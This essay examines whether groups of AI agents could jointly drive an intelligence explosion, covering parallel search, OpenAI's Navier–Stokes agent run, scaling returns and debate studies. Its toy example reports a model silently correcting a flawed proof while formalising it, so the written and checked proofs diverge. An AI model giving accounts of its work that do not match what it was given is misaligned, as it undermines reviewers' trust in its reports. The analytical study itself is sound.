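# Could interacting AI agents produce an intelligence explosion together?

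## What it would mean for many agents to cause an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. People usually picture one machine that keeps redesigning itself, but many AI systems might also cause an explosion by working together, even if none could do so alone. For example, one system might find an improvement, another might check it, and a thousand more might build on it the next day. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect a "plural, social" explosion of this kind. The idea is much older than today's AI, and its meaning is easy to leave vague.

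A model is a trained AI program, and its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow. An AI agent is a running instance of a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to pursue a task over many steps. A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose work depends on what they pass to one another. An agent ecosystem is a population of agents that many different people or firms run and that no single designer planned as a whole.

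Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, says weak forms of it are arguably under way already, such as AI-assisted chip design and the automated tuning of training settings. Recursive self-improvement alone is therefore not an intelligence explosion. Take-off is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and a slow take-off could happen without an explosion. People describe take-off by its speed and by where it happens, such as inside one laboratory or across a whole economy.

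People often use "singularity" as a synonym for "intelligence explosion", but *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes the two. It defines a singularity as infinite change in finite time, and an intelligence explosion as only a rapid increase of intelligence far beyond the human level. Physics probably rules out infinite change, but it gives much less reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion is possible.

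### Good's argument for one machine

Most later writers start from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, but declined to guess what principles they would use.

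Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His premises imply a series of machines, each better than the last, but don't specify how much better each one is or how long it takes to build, so the series could rise forever and still level off. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore recast the argument as a question about growth rates, asking how much further improvement a mind gets by reinvesting its cognitive work in better cognition.

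Good's argument needs an extra premise about how quickly research gets harder. An older argument of Yudkowsky's, which Hutter quotes, helps show why. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of research work, and that AIs running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This follows only if every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each one takes twice as much work as the one before, the faster researchers only just keep pace, and speed keeps doubling every two years. A formula for accelerating progress can make the premise about difficulty exact.

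However, the argument only requires something that is better than people at designing AI, which could be a group of agents rather than a single machine.

### The idea of a group

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave an early version of this idea. He listed several routes to greater-than-human intelligence, including a superhuman computer and large computer networks that, together with "their associated users", might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. He thought system administrators already depended on the "group mind" of Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, to keep their machines running. He also guessed that the internet, as a combined tool of humans and machines, might bring on the singularity before anything else did.

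Vinge suggested this without explaining how messages between many ordinary minds would add up to a superhuman one. In his account, the network produces only the first greater-than-human intelligence. He explained the runaway that follows much as Good did: once such an intelligence drives progress, progress speeds up, and part of that progress is the creation of still greater intelligence. Hutter's article goes further and treats the group as the standard case, assuming a society of interacting software agents that are intelligent enough to construct the next, more intelligent generation.

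The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted out what kind of superiority a group could have. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes the definitions:

- A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster".
- A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects, and its overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system.
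- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

A collective can improve by gaining members or by organising them better, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter. It does best on work that its members can divide up and do at the same time. *Are corporations superintelligent*, a short piece on LessWrong, notes that a company can design every part of a smartphone but could never play great chess at one second a move, however many people it employed.

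The reading-group guide argues that a comparable speed superintelligence could do at least as well as a collective at anything, because it doesn't have to split up the task and has less communication overhead. For example, one person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact online ten times sooner, while ten people at normal speed would find it only a little sooner than one. The guide offers diversity as a counterexample, since members of a group may bring different knowledge and approaches, but adds that one fast system could also vary its approach over time. Numbers may substitute even less well for quality than for speed. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living", run at high speed, would add up to any human insight, and the same doubt applies to a thousand dogs together.

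Bostrom replies that the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do immediately (their direct reach), but have the same indirect reach because each could eventually build the others. To cause an explosion, a collective of human-level researchers would therefore have to invent a quality superintelligence, but would not have to out-think one. That requires far less than Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence, which covers many general domains. A group that excelled only at AI research might be enough. A group could also meet the full definition and never build anything smarter than itself.

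### Are 10,000 copies one system or many?

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of one model. The copies could count as one system, because they have the same trained parameters and much the same tendencies given the same input, or as 10,000, because each has its own task and working memory and makes its own mistakes.

Writers differ on when a group counts as a single superintelligence. In an earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom did not count corporations or the scientific community as superintelligences because they are "not sufficiently integrated" to be intellects; nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances. They avoid the problem of counting minds by requiring that a superintelligence reliably outperform tens of thousands of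 well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. Vinge suggested that the bandwidth of the connection between minds might separate self from others, which makes the distinction a matter of degree.

Vinge's suggestion is the most useful of these because it concerns what the copies exchange rather than what they are. If the 10,000 copies answer 10,000 customers, none of them would do anything differently if the rest vanished, so the company is using one tool many times. If the copies all work on one piece of software and each builds on what the others have finished, most of the work depends on exchange, and the copies form a multi-agent system even though they are identical. Genewein and colleagues note that, at the extreme, identical copies can share the learning signal itself by averaging the adjustments that each copy's experience makes to the model's parameters. It then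 makes little difference whether we call them 10,000 learners or one learner with the experience of 10,000 copies.

So the head count settles nothing. What matters for a joint explosion is how much of the result depends on exchange between the agents.

### The equal-compute comparison

The equal-compute comparison directly tests whether interaction between agents caused a result. It gives the same total computation to agents that work in isolation, without exchanging messages, to see whether the result still occurs. Another version gives all the computation to a single agent.

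In a hypothetical example, one agent solves 40 of 100 problems, and ten agents that discuss their answers solve 60. The ten agents use at least ten times as much computation, and more if they spend some of it reading one another's messages. Ten isolated agents given the same total computation, with an automatic rule picking one answer from their attempts, solve 55. So 15 of the 20 extra problems come from making more attempts, and only five from discussion.

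Two problems can distort the comparison. First, isolated agents still need a way to turn ten answers into one, and if the discussing group has a better method of choosing, the test measures the effect of that method as well as the effect of the messages. Second, a single agent with the computation of 10,000 may match the group's answer but take thousands of times as long, and an intelligence explosion is by definition fast. Isolated agents running in parallel are therefore a harder baseline for the group to beat, since they have the same computation and the same deadline.

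A group that fails the test might still accelerate AI progress enormously. But if 10,000 isolated copies could do AI research as well as 10,000 connected ones, the acceleration would come from the extra labour, not from the agents working together. No one can run a whole laboratory or economy both with and without messages between agents, so the evidence has to come from small experiments, and what holds for ten agents may not hold for a million.

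### Level effects and growth effects

A group of agents can be far more productive than the same agents working separately with the same compute, and still not cause an intelligence explosion. Suppose 100 agents working separately each solve two research problems a week, for a total of 200. Organised into a team, with no extra compute, they solve 1,000. If the team continues to solve 1,000 problems every week, the gain from organising is a level effect, a one-off increase in capability. An explosion would require a growth effect, a lasting rise in the rate of progress, which can arise only if something the team produces makes the team better.

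Genewein and colleagues similarly distinguish a collective that scales once on a fixed budget from one that reinvests the resources its efficiency frees, so that improvements compound. Even then, compounding does not guarantee acceleration. The table follows four versions of the team, each starting at 1,000 problems a week.

| What the team's work does to the team | Start | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
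|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Improves it by 20% in the first quarter, then by half as much each quarter | 1,000 | 1,320 | 1,421 | 1,454 |
| Improves it by 10% every quarter | 1,000 | 1,210 | 1,464 | 2,144 |
| Improves it by 10% in the first quarter, then by twice as much each quarter | 1,000 | 1,320 | 3,326 | 3.7 million |

The team whose gains halve improves itself recursively but still ends up with a level effect, spread over two years. Steady gains of 10% a quarter are a growth effect, but they double output only every 22 months or so, which is hardly an explosion. Only the team with doubling gains explodes, and no real team could keep that up for long. Yet after six months, its output is exactly the same as that of the team that is about to stall. Genewein and colleagues make the general point that when accelerating and decelerating forces compete,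 the difference between their rates is hard to measure at the onset. A burst of progress after someone connects many agents is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the sizes of the next two gains are more informative.

For agents to cause an intelligence explosion together, exchange between them has to produce a strong growth effect. Four mechanisms might do this. In parallel search, many agents try different solutions at once and the group keeps the best. In debate and checking, agents criticise one another's answers so that fewer mistakes get through. When agents share results, each can build on what the others discover. With specialisation and trade, each agent concentrates on what it does best and gets the rest from others, which may free computation for further improvement.

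## Many agents searching for a solution in parallel

Parallel search requires less cooperation than any other way of using many agents. The agents don't need to communicate while they work, and at the end someone collects their results and picks the best. Companies already sell products that work this way. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, in which several agents work on the same task at once.

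A search starts when someone splits the problem or varies it. A drug company with a list of 10,000 compounds can give 100 agents 100 compounds each. A mathematician with an unsolved problem doesn't know in advance what the pieces of the proof are, so she can instead give each agent a different version of the problem or a different method to try. A checker (a person, a program or another agent) then tests what the agents produce. The group keeps the best result, or merges the useful parts of several results and searches again from there.

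Splitting a list of possible solutions among 100 agents only makes the search faster. They finish in about a hundredth of the time but do the same total work. When agents make varied attempts at a hard problem, however, the group can nearly always succeed even if each agent nearly always fails.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each agent solves the problem with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so one agent's failure doesn't make another's more likely. A single agent fails with probability 1 − p, and all n agents fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

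| Chance for one agent (p) | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a solution is nearly useless alone, but a group of 10,000 such agents is almost certain to find one. Adding another 90,000 agents would barely improve the group's odds. If each agent's chance were ten times smaller, the group would need about ten times as many agents to keep the same odds.

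Nothing in the formula depends on messages, so it describes what isolated copies can do and gives the baseline for an equal-compute comparison.

### When more attempts don't help

If p is zero for every copy, no number of copies will help. More searchers help when a route to the solution exists but is long, though they may not help at all when nobody can see a route. The physicist Edward Witten's comments on the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the equations behind particle physics, illustrate both cases. In the 1980s, Tadeusz Balaban developed techniques for the first part of the problem. Witten saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme, only great complexity, and he said in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. An OpenAI model has since proved the first part by building on Balaban's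 techniques. Witten thinks there is nothing comparable to build on for the second part, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

It is hard to tell whether p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is small or zero. If p is 0.001, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 independent attempts will all fail, so 1,000 failures don't show that another 9,000 attempts would be wasted.

The formula also fails when agents' errors are correlated. Copies of one model learned from the same data and tend to miss the same things. Suppose the model lacks an idea needed to solve nine problems in ten, so p is zero for those, and p is 0.01 for the tenth. A single agent's average success rate is still 0.001, but 10,000 agents now solve only one problem in ten rather than nearly all, and 1,000 agents would do just as well.

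Messages let agents share ideas, but they can make this worse by making the agents less independent. An agent that reads a persuasive wrong idea is more likely to fail in the same way as the agent that wrote it, and Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* warns that large groups of agents may be prone to groupthink.

A correct answer is of little use if nobody can recognise it. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 0.001 chance of being right, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. It will accept about ten right answers and 100 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only one time in eleven. Adding agents doesn't fix this, because right and wrong answers increase in the same proportion. The rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers has to be well below each agent's chance of being right. Harder problems therefore need better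 checkers, because agents are less likely to solve them.

Mathematics has an unusually good way to check proposed solutions. Software can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. An AI model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, but a mathematician can ignore all those that fail the check, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* explains. A person still has to confirm that the code states the intended problem. AI researchers can test a proposed change by training a model with it and measuring the result, but this usually costs far more than running Lean, and an improvement in a small model may vanish in a large one.

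### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

The best-known parallel search by AI agents is OpenAI's attempt to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The open question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which has a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The official problem statement has four versions. Solving A or B means proving that the flow always stays smooth, while solving C or D means proving that it can break down, with an outside force allowed to push the fluid.

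According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of them. The agents ran on a new internal model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its public model. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and message other agents in their own group. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

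The first success came on one of several easier problems that OpenAI had added to the list, which concerned the Euler equations. These are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours and produced a proof that the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force.

OpenAI then concentrated on Navier–Stokes. The group that solved it had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it reached a proof of versions C and D on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents were launched. Those 88 hours include the time before OpenAI had the Euler result, so the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes was shorter. The Navier–Stokes work involved 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, the word fragments a model produces. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

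The complete formal check therefore came after the search. During the search, the agents and OpenAI's staff had to judge by other means which ideas were worth pursuing.

People also did a good deal to direct the search. OpenAI's staff:

- gave different groups different versions of the problem, including the versions that asked for opposite answers;
- encouraged the groups to try a variety of approaches;
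- moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution;
- switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available;
- used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others.

The successful group received guidance of this last kind. OpenAI thus addressed the trade-off between independence and shared ideas by letting separate groups diverge and then merging what they had found. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together.

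The agents also had a promising route to follow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the method to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built blowups by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions. The combined outside force was rough, but the prize problem requires a smooth one. Removing the roughness was a formidable task, though much narrower than the original question. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work had probably raised the formula's p a great deal before OpenAI launched any agents.

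### How much did working together contribute?

OpenAI reported no run in which isolated agents had the same model, hints and computation as the interacting agents, so how much interaction contributed to the result is unknown. The successful group had more agents than the Euler group, but it also had the Euler solution, a better model and insights collected from other groups, so comparing the two groups doesn't show the effect of adding agents.

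The message count doesn't settle the question either. The 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages, an average of 270 each, or one for every 48,000 tokens of output. Even if the average message were 1,000 tokens long, messages would make up about 2% of what the agents wrote, so the agents apparently spent most of their effort on their own work. But a single message can contain an idea that every other agent needs, and output tokens don't measure the effort spent reading.

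Navier–Stokes may not have needed more agents than Euler, even though 10,000 worked on it and only 100 worked on Euler. OpenAI didn't try 100 agents on Navier–Stokes with the same hints and the later model, so nobody knows whether the other 9,900 were necessary or only brought the result forward by a few days.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was also on OpenAI's September list and remained unsolved after the September run. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. This suggests that a good choice of approach can matter as much as the number of attempts. It doesn't show that large groups are unnecessary,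 because OpenAI had moved its agents away from the problem and one mathematician can run many copies of a model.

A proper test would give 10,000 isolated agents the same model, the same starting hints and 130 billion tokens, and accept any proof that Lean verified. Repeating the test on several problems would be better, since a single success or failure could be luck. Each run would cost several million dollars, which probably explains why nobody has reported one.

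### Where the proof stands

The Clay Mathematics Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had been working on related equations with Alpöge, questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on the pair's drafts in Codex. OpenAI denies doing so.

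In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that OpenAI's Lean code does not match its written proof. For example, one estimate in the written proof uses four more derivatives of a function than the quantity it bounds, but the closest theorem in the code uses five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, both an estimate and the argument for it differ. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

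A toy example shows how such a mismatch can arise. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about a cubic polynomial and a proof that factorised the polynomial incorrectly, then asked it to write the proof in Lean. The model returned a valid proof with the correct factorisation. Lean can't detect the original mistake because it receives only the repaired version.

Lean is good enough to check whether a group has proved the theorem, but that check doesn't make every intermediate step in the accompanying paper safe for another group to reuse when merging results.

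A stronger result may already exist. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a blowup with no outside force on 20 November. They had not released a file of numerical data needed to check a key step, so other mathematicians could not yet fully verify the result.

### How the gains grow with the number of agents

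In October 2026 Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, argued on the blog Noahpinion that more agents buy speed but add little ability to solve harder problems. His argument depends on the shape of the returns:

- With linear returns, twice as many agents produce twice as much. Independent jobs, such as answering separate customers, can work like this.
- With power-law returns, output grows as the number of agents raised to some exponent. An exponent below 1 means diminishing returns. Doubling output takes four times as many agents if the exponent is 0.5, 32 times as many if it is 0.2, and 1,024 times as many if it is 0.1.
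- With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount.
- With saturating returns, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and output approaches a ceiling.

The table gives an invented example of each, with the output of one agent set to 1. In the logarithmic example, each tenfold increase in the number of agents adds 0.5. In the saturating example, the first tenfold increase adds 0.5, and each later one adds half as much as the one before.

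| Returns | 10 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | 1 billion agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 billion |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | 31,600 |
| Power law, exponent 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Logarithmic | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Saturating | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

An experiment with 100 agents could easily rule out linear returns here, but it could barely distinguish the last three rows from one another. The weak power law overtakes the logarithmic curve only at about a million agents.

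Naam thinks the clearest experimental evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse on hard problems. At the scale of 100 agents, he finds measured gains far lower than those assumed by researchers who predict an intelligence explosion, some of whom assume that doubling the number of AI researchers at least doubles the number of papers. When he extends the comparison to a billion agents, the gap becomes enormous. He concedes that the experiments are imperfect and too few, and I would put much more weight on the comparison at 100 agents than on the one at a billion.

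Naam also cites figures from inside OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If the number of experiments followed a power law in tokens, the exponent would be about 0.1. This is suggestive, but tokens are a poor measure of the number of agents. Experiments also need their own computers, and a shortage of those could limit how many are run, however many agents are available to plan them.

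These experiments are also hard to compare with models of an explosion because they test whether a bigger group can solve a hard problem that a smaller group can't, whereas a research field has many open problems that extra researchers can divide among themselves. If 100 agents improve 100 separate parts of an AI system, their returns could be close to linear, even though 100 agents working on any one part would be mostly redundant. Naam allows for this when he says that more agents can solve many problems faster. His pessimism depends on the claim that self-improvement will need conceptual breakthroughs, which he expects but does not prove.

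### Why longer tasks make numbers less useful

The half-life model by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord helps explain why returns on hard problems might be logarithmic. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, so its success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task, measured by how long it would take a person. *Agent economics a BOTEC on feasibility* (2026) gives the example of an agent that completes a one-hour task 50% of the time, a two-hour task about 25% of the time and a four-hour task about 6% of the time.

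We can put these success rates into the formula for parallel attempts, assuming independent errors and a perfect checker. One agent has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task. Ten agents have the same chance of completing a 3.9-hour task, 100 agents a 7.2-hour task, 1,000 agents a 10.5-hour task and 10,000 agents a 13.8-hour task. From ten agents upwards, each tenfold increase adds about 3.3 hours, so the task length grows logarithmically with the number of agents.

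Improving the model extends the group's reach far more than adding agents does. If each agent could do a two-hour task half the time, the reach of 10,000 agents would double to 27.6 hours. Matching that with the original agents would take about 144 million of them. This is a reason to suspect that OpenAI's new model contributed more to the Navier–Stokes result than the size of the group did, although the half-life model may not apply to mathematical proofs.

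The model also implies that costs rise very quickly with task length. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, points out that forecasts based on the growing length of AI tasks leave out what the work costs. Parallel search makes this omission more serious, because someone has to pay for every failed attempt. Suppose an attempt costs $10 for each hour of task length. With the half-life of one hour, a success on a one-hour task costs $20 on average. A success on a ten-hour task takes an average of 1,024 attempts at $100 each, or about $100,000. On a 20-hour task, a success costs about $210 million, while a person paid $100 an hour would do the task for $2,000.

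Ord has described a similarly discouraging relationship between error and computation, though not for groups of agents. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that each halving of the remaining error takes a million times as much computation. That is a power law with an exponent of only 0.05.

Substantial costs can still be acceptable when one success is valuable enough. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes effort at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion output tokens from all the attempted problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the 130 billion for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, which is several times the prize money but small compared with a large AI company's budget.

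The exponential cost comes from assuming that an attempt either succeeds as a whole or is worthless. If a checker could test a ten-hour task after every hour, an agent could save each correct step and repeat only the failures. It would need about two attempts per step, or 20 one-hour attempts in total, which would cost $200 instead of $100,000. A single agent could do this, but if ten agents tried each step in parallel, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one succeeded on the first try. So the logarithmic result applies to problems that nobody can check until the end. Where people can break a problem into steps and check each one, parallel agents are much more useful than Ord's model implies.

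Training may also change the returns. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, giving them tools to message each other and encouraging them to pursue goals together. Brown said this was very difficult and earlier attempts to make agents cooperate had not worked well. Experiments on models without such training may underestimate what later groups can do. Those experiments are a better guide to the gains from extra attempts, which depend on p and the checker, than to the gains from cooperation.

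## Agents that debate, check and divide roles

Parallel search gives a group more attempts at a problem, but each attempt is limited by the ability of the agent making it. Agents that exchange evidence and criticism might also make better attempts, which matters most for problems that no copy can solve alone.

An agent that starts from different assumptions may notice what the others missed. A critic may see the flaw in an argument more easily than its author does, and a checker can rerun the code or reread the source behind a claim. Giving agents specialised roles lets each one use instructions and tools suited to its job.

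Agents in a team also have separate context windows. A context window is the text a model can take into account at once, including its instructions, the documents it has read and its own earlier work. Models use long contexts imperfectly, so an agent that has read 30 documents may overlook a sentence in one of them. If three agents read ten documents each, every agent has less text to confuse it but knows the other 20 documents only through summaries.

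### One task, step by step

Suppose an investor asks whether a company can afford to buy a rival. A lead agent splits the question among three sub-agents. One reads the news and regulators' announcements, another reads the company's financial filings, and the third estimates what the purchase would do to the business. Each returns a half-page summary. The lead agent combines the summaries into a report, and a checker reviews the report.

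Suppose the agent reading the filings mistakes a debt of $4 billion for $400 million. A checker that opens the filing will catch the mistake, but one that sees only the summary probably won't, because $400 million is plausible. The mistake is even harder to catch if the lead agent has passed the figure to another sub-agent, which used it to calculate interest payments, because the report then contains two wrong numbers that are consistent with each other.

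Mistakes in the plan can spread furthest. If the lead agent leaves pension obligations out of the plan, no sub-agent looks for them, and a checker that tests every sentence of the report will miss the omission.

If each sub-agent gets its part right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three parts are right only 73% of the time. A checker that repairs half the mistakes raises this to 86%. However, a single agent doing all three parts could also spend time checking its work. The team does better only if its checker finds mistakes that the agent that did the work would have missed, or if shorter contexts lead to fewer mistakes. These gains must also outweigh the harm from whatever the summaries leave out.

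### When discussion improves an answer

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical argument for using one agent. A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that a summary of the evidence can't reveal more about the right answer than the evidence itself. An ideal agent that reads everything can therefore do at least as well as one that reads only other agents' messages. Real models aren't ideal, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up, or occasionally win, when a long or noisy context makes a single agent miss things.

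The argument assumes that one agent can have all the evidence. If the evidence is scattered, exchange may be essential. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a paper on how to compare teams with single agents fairly, uses an example that amounts to three coin tosses. Three agents each see one toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. An agent that knows only one or two of the tosses can only guess, but an agent that knows all three can work out the answer. The three agents would therefore always be right if they reported their tosses to one another. If they voted without communicating, they would do no better than chance, even if there were a million of them.

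Agents still have to use what they hear from each other. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested whether they do with the Hidden Profile task, in which each agent gets a different part of the evidence. Debating agents did better than a pool of isolated samples that had a smaller budget. But they did worse than a placebo version with mismatched content, and worse than random guessing among the four options.

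When every agent has the same evidence, the effect of debate depends on how often agents switch from wrong to right and from right to wrong. In a simple model from the same paper, a wrong agent becomes right in each round with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right before a round, that share changes by (1 − p)a − pb. It stops changing when p reaches a/(a + b).

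For example, suppose a is 20% and b is 10%. The share of right agents then moves towards 67%, wherever it starts. A group that begins at 50% rises to 55% after one round, but a group that begins at 80% falls to 76%. Debate harms the stronger group even though a wrong agent is twice as likely to correct itself as a right agent is to switch to a wrong answer. It's unrealistic to assume that a and b don't depend on how many other agents are right, but the model helps explain why debate can make weak agents more accurate and strong ones less so, and why proof matters more than persuasion. If agents gave up an answer only when someone proved it wrong, b would be zero and debate couldn't reduce the share of right agents.

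### Voices inside one model

A single model may already get some of the benefits of a discussion. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that these steps work like a conversation among several points of view, which they call a society of thought.

The researchers collected answers to 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from ordinary models not trained to reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro then counted four kinds of conversational behaviour in each answer: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting views against each other, and reconciling them. After adjusting for answer length, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to shift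 perspective.

Gemini also divided each chain among distinct "voices". To test how reliably it could do this, the researchers gave it transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. It matched words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. A reasoning chain has no real speakers to compare with, though, so the number of voices in it is a matter of interpretation.

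To test whether the behaviours they had counted help, the researchers intervened in a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, and chose one that is active on words such as "Oh!" that express surprise or realisation. They strengthened this feature while the model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on 1,024 problems rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Pushing the feature in the opposite direction lowered it to 23.8%.

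The intervention also made the model check its results and change course more often. Surprise may therefore help by interrupting a bad line of reasoning, whether or not it resembles a second speaker. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature had a much weaker effect, improving accuracy by only about four percentage points more than strengthening a random feature of another kind.

The same researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters to play Countdown, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. It questioned and contradicted itself more as it improved. They then prepared other copies for this training with either written dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems. After 40 steps, the copies prepared with dialogues reached about 38% accuracy and those prepared with monologues 28%. In a second small model, the accuracies were 40% and 18% after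 150 steps. But an unprepared copy of the first model eventually caught up with the copy prepared with dialogues, so in that case dialogue made learning faster without raising the final accuracy.

Evans and colleagues, two of whom worked on the study, conclude that "robust reasoning is a social process". They imagine an agent that faces a hard problem, creates a society of copies to discuss it, and lets any copy that gets stuck create a smaller society of its own.

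That goes well beyond the experiments, which involved no separate agents. The voices in a reasoning chain share one context window, so no information is lost in summaries passed between them, but they also give the model no new documents or tools. The results may help explain why teams of agents disappoint, because a model that already criticizes its own reasoning has less to gain from another agent's criticism. They are good evidence that self-criticism can improve reasoning, but they don't show much about whether the criticism should come from another agent.

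### Comparing one agent with a team

Researchers often compare a team of agents with one run of a single agent, which uses far less computation. This comparison can make debate look helpful when it isn't. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reports an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which, averaged over 14 pairings of models and tests, a single run was right 67.0% of the time and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. But a simple majority vote among the five agents' first answers, before they had read anything from one another, was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate made their collective answers less accurate on average.

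Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the same pattern across nine studies. In 123 comparisons, teams beat a single run and were also tested against a baseline that used several samples. In 53 of those, the teams' advantage disappeared against this stronger baseline. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points below baselines that used several samples or a matched budget. The nine studies appear to include the two described next, so these results aren't separate evidence.

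Debate's token use also grows faster than the number of agents, because each agent reads what all the others wrote. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, if an agent's answer is as long as its instructions, two rounds of debate among five agents use as many tokens as 20 answers from agents working alone, and two rounds among 100 agents use as many as 5,150.

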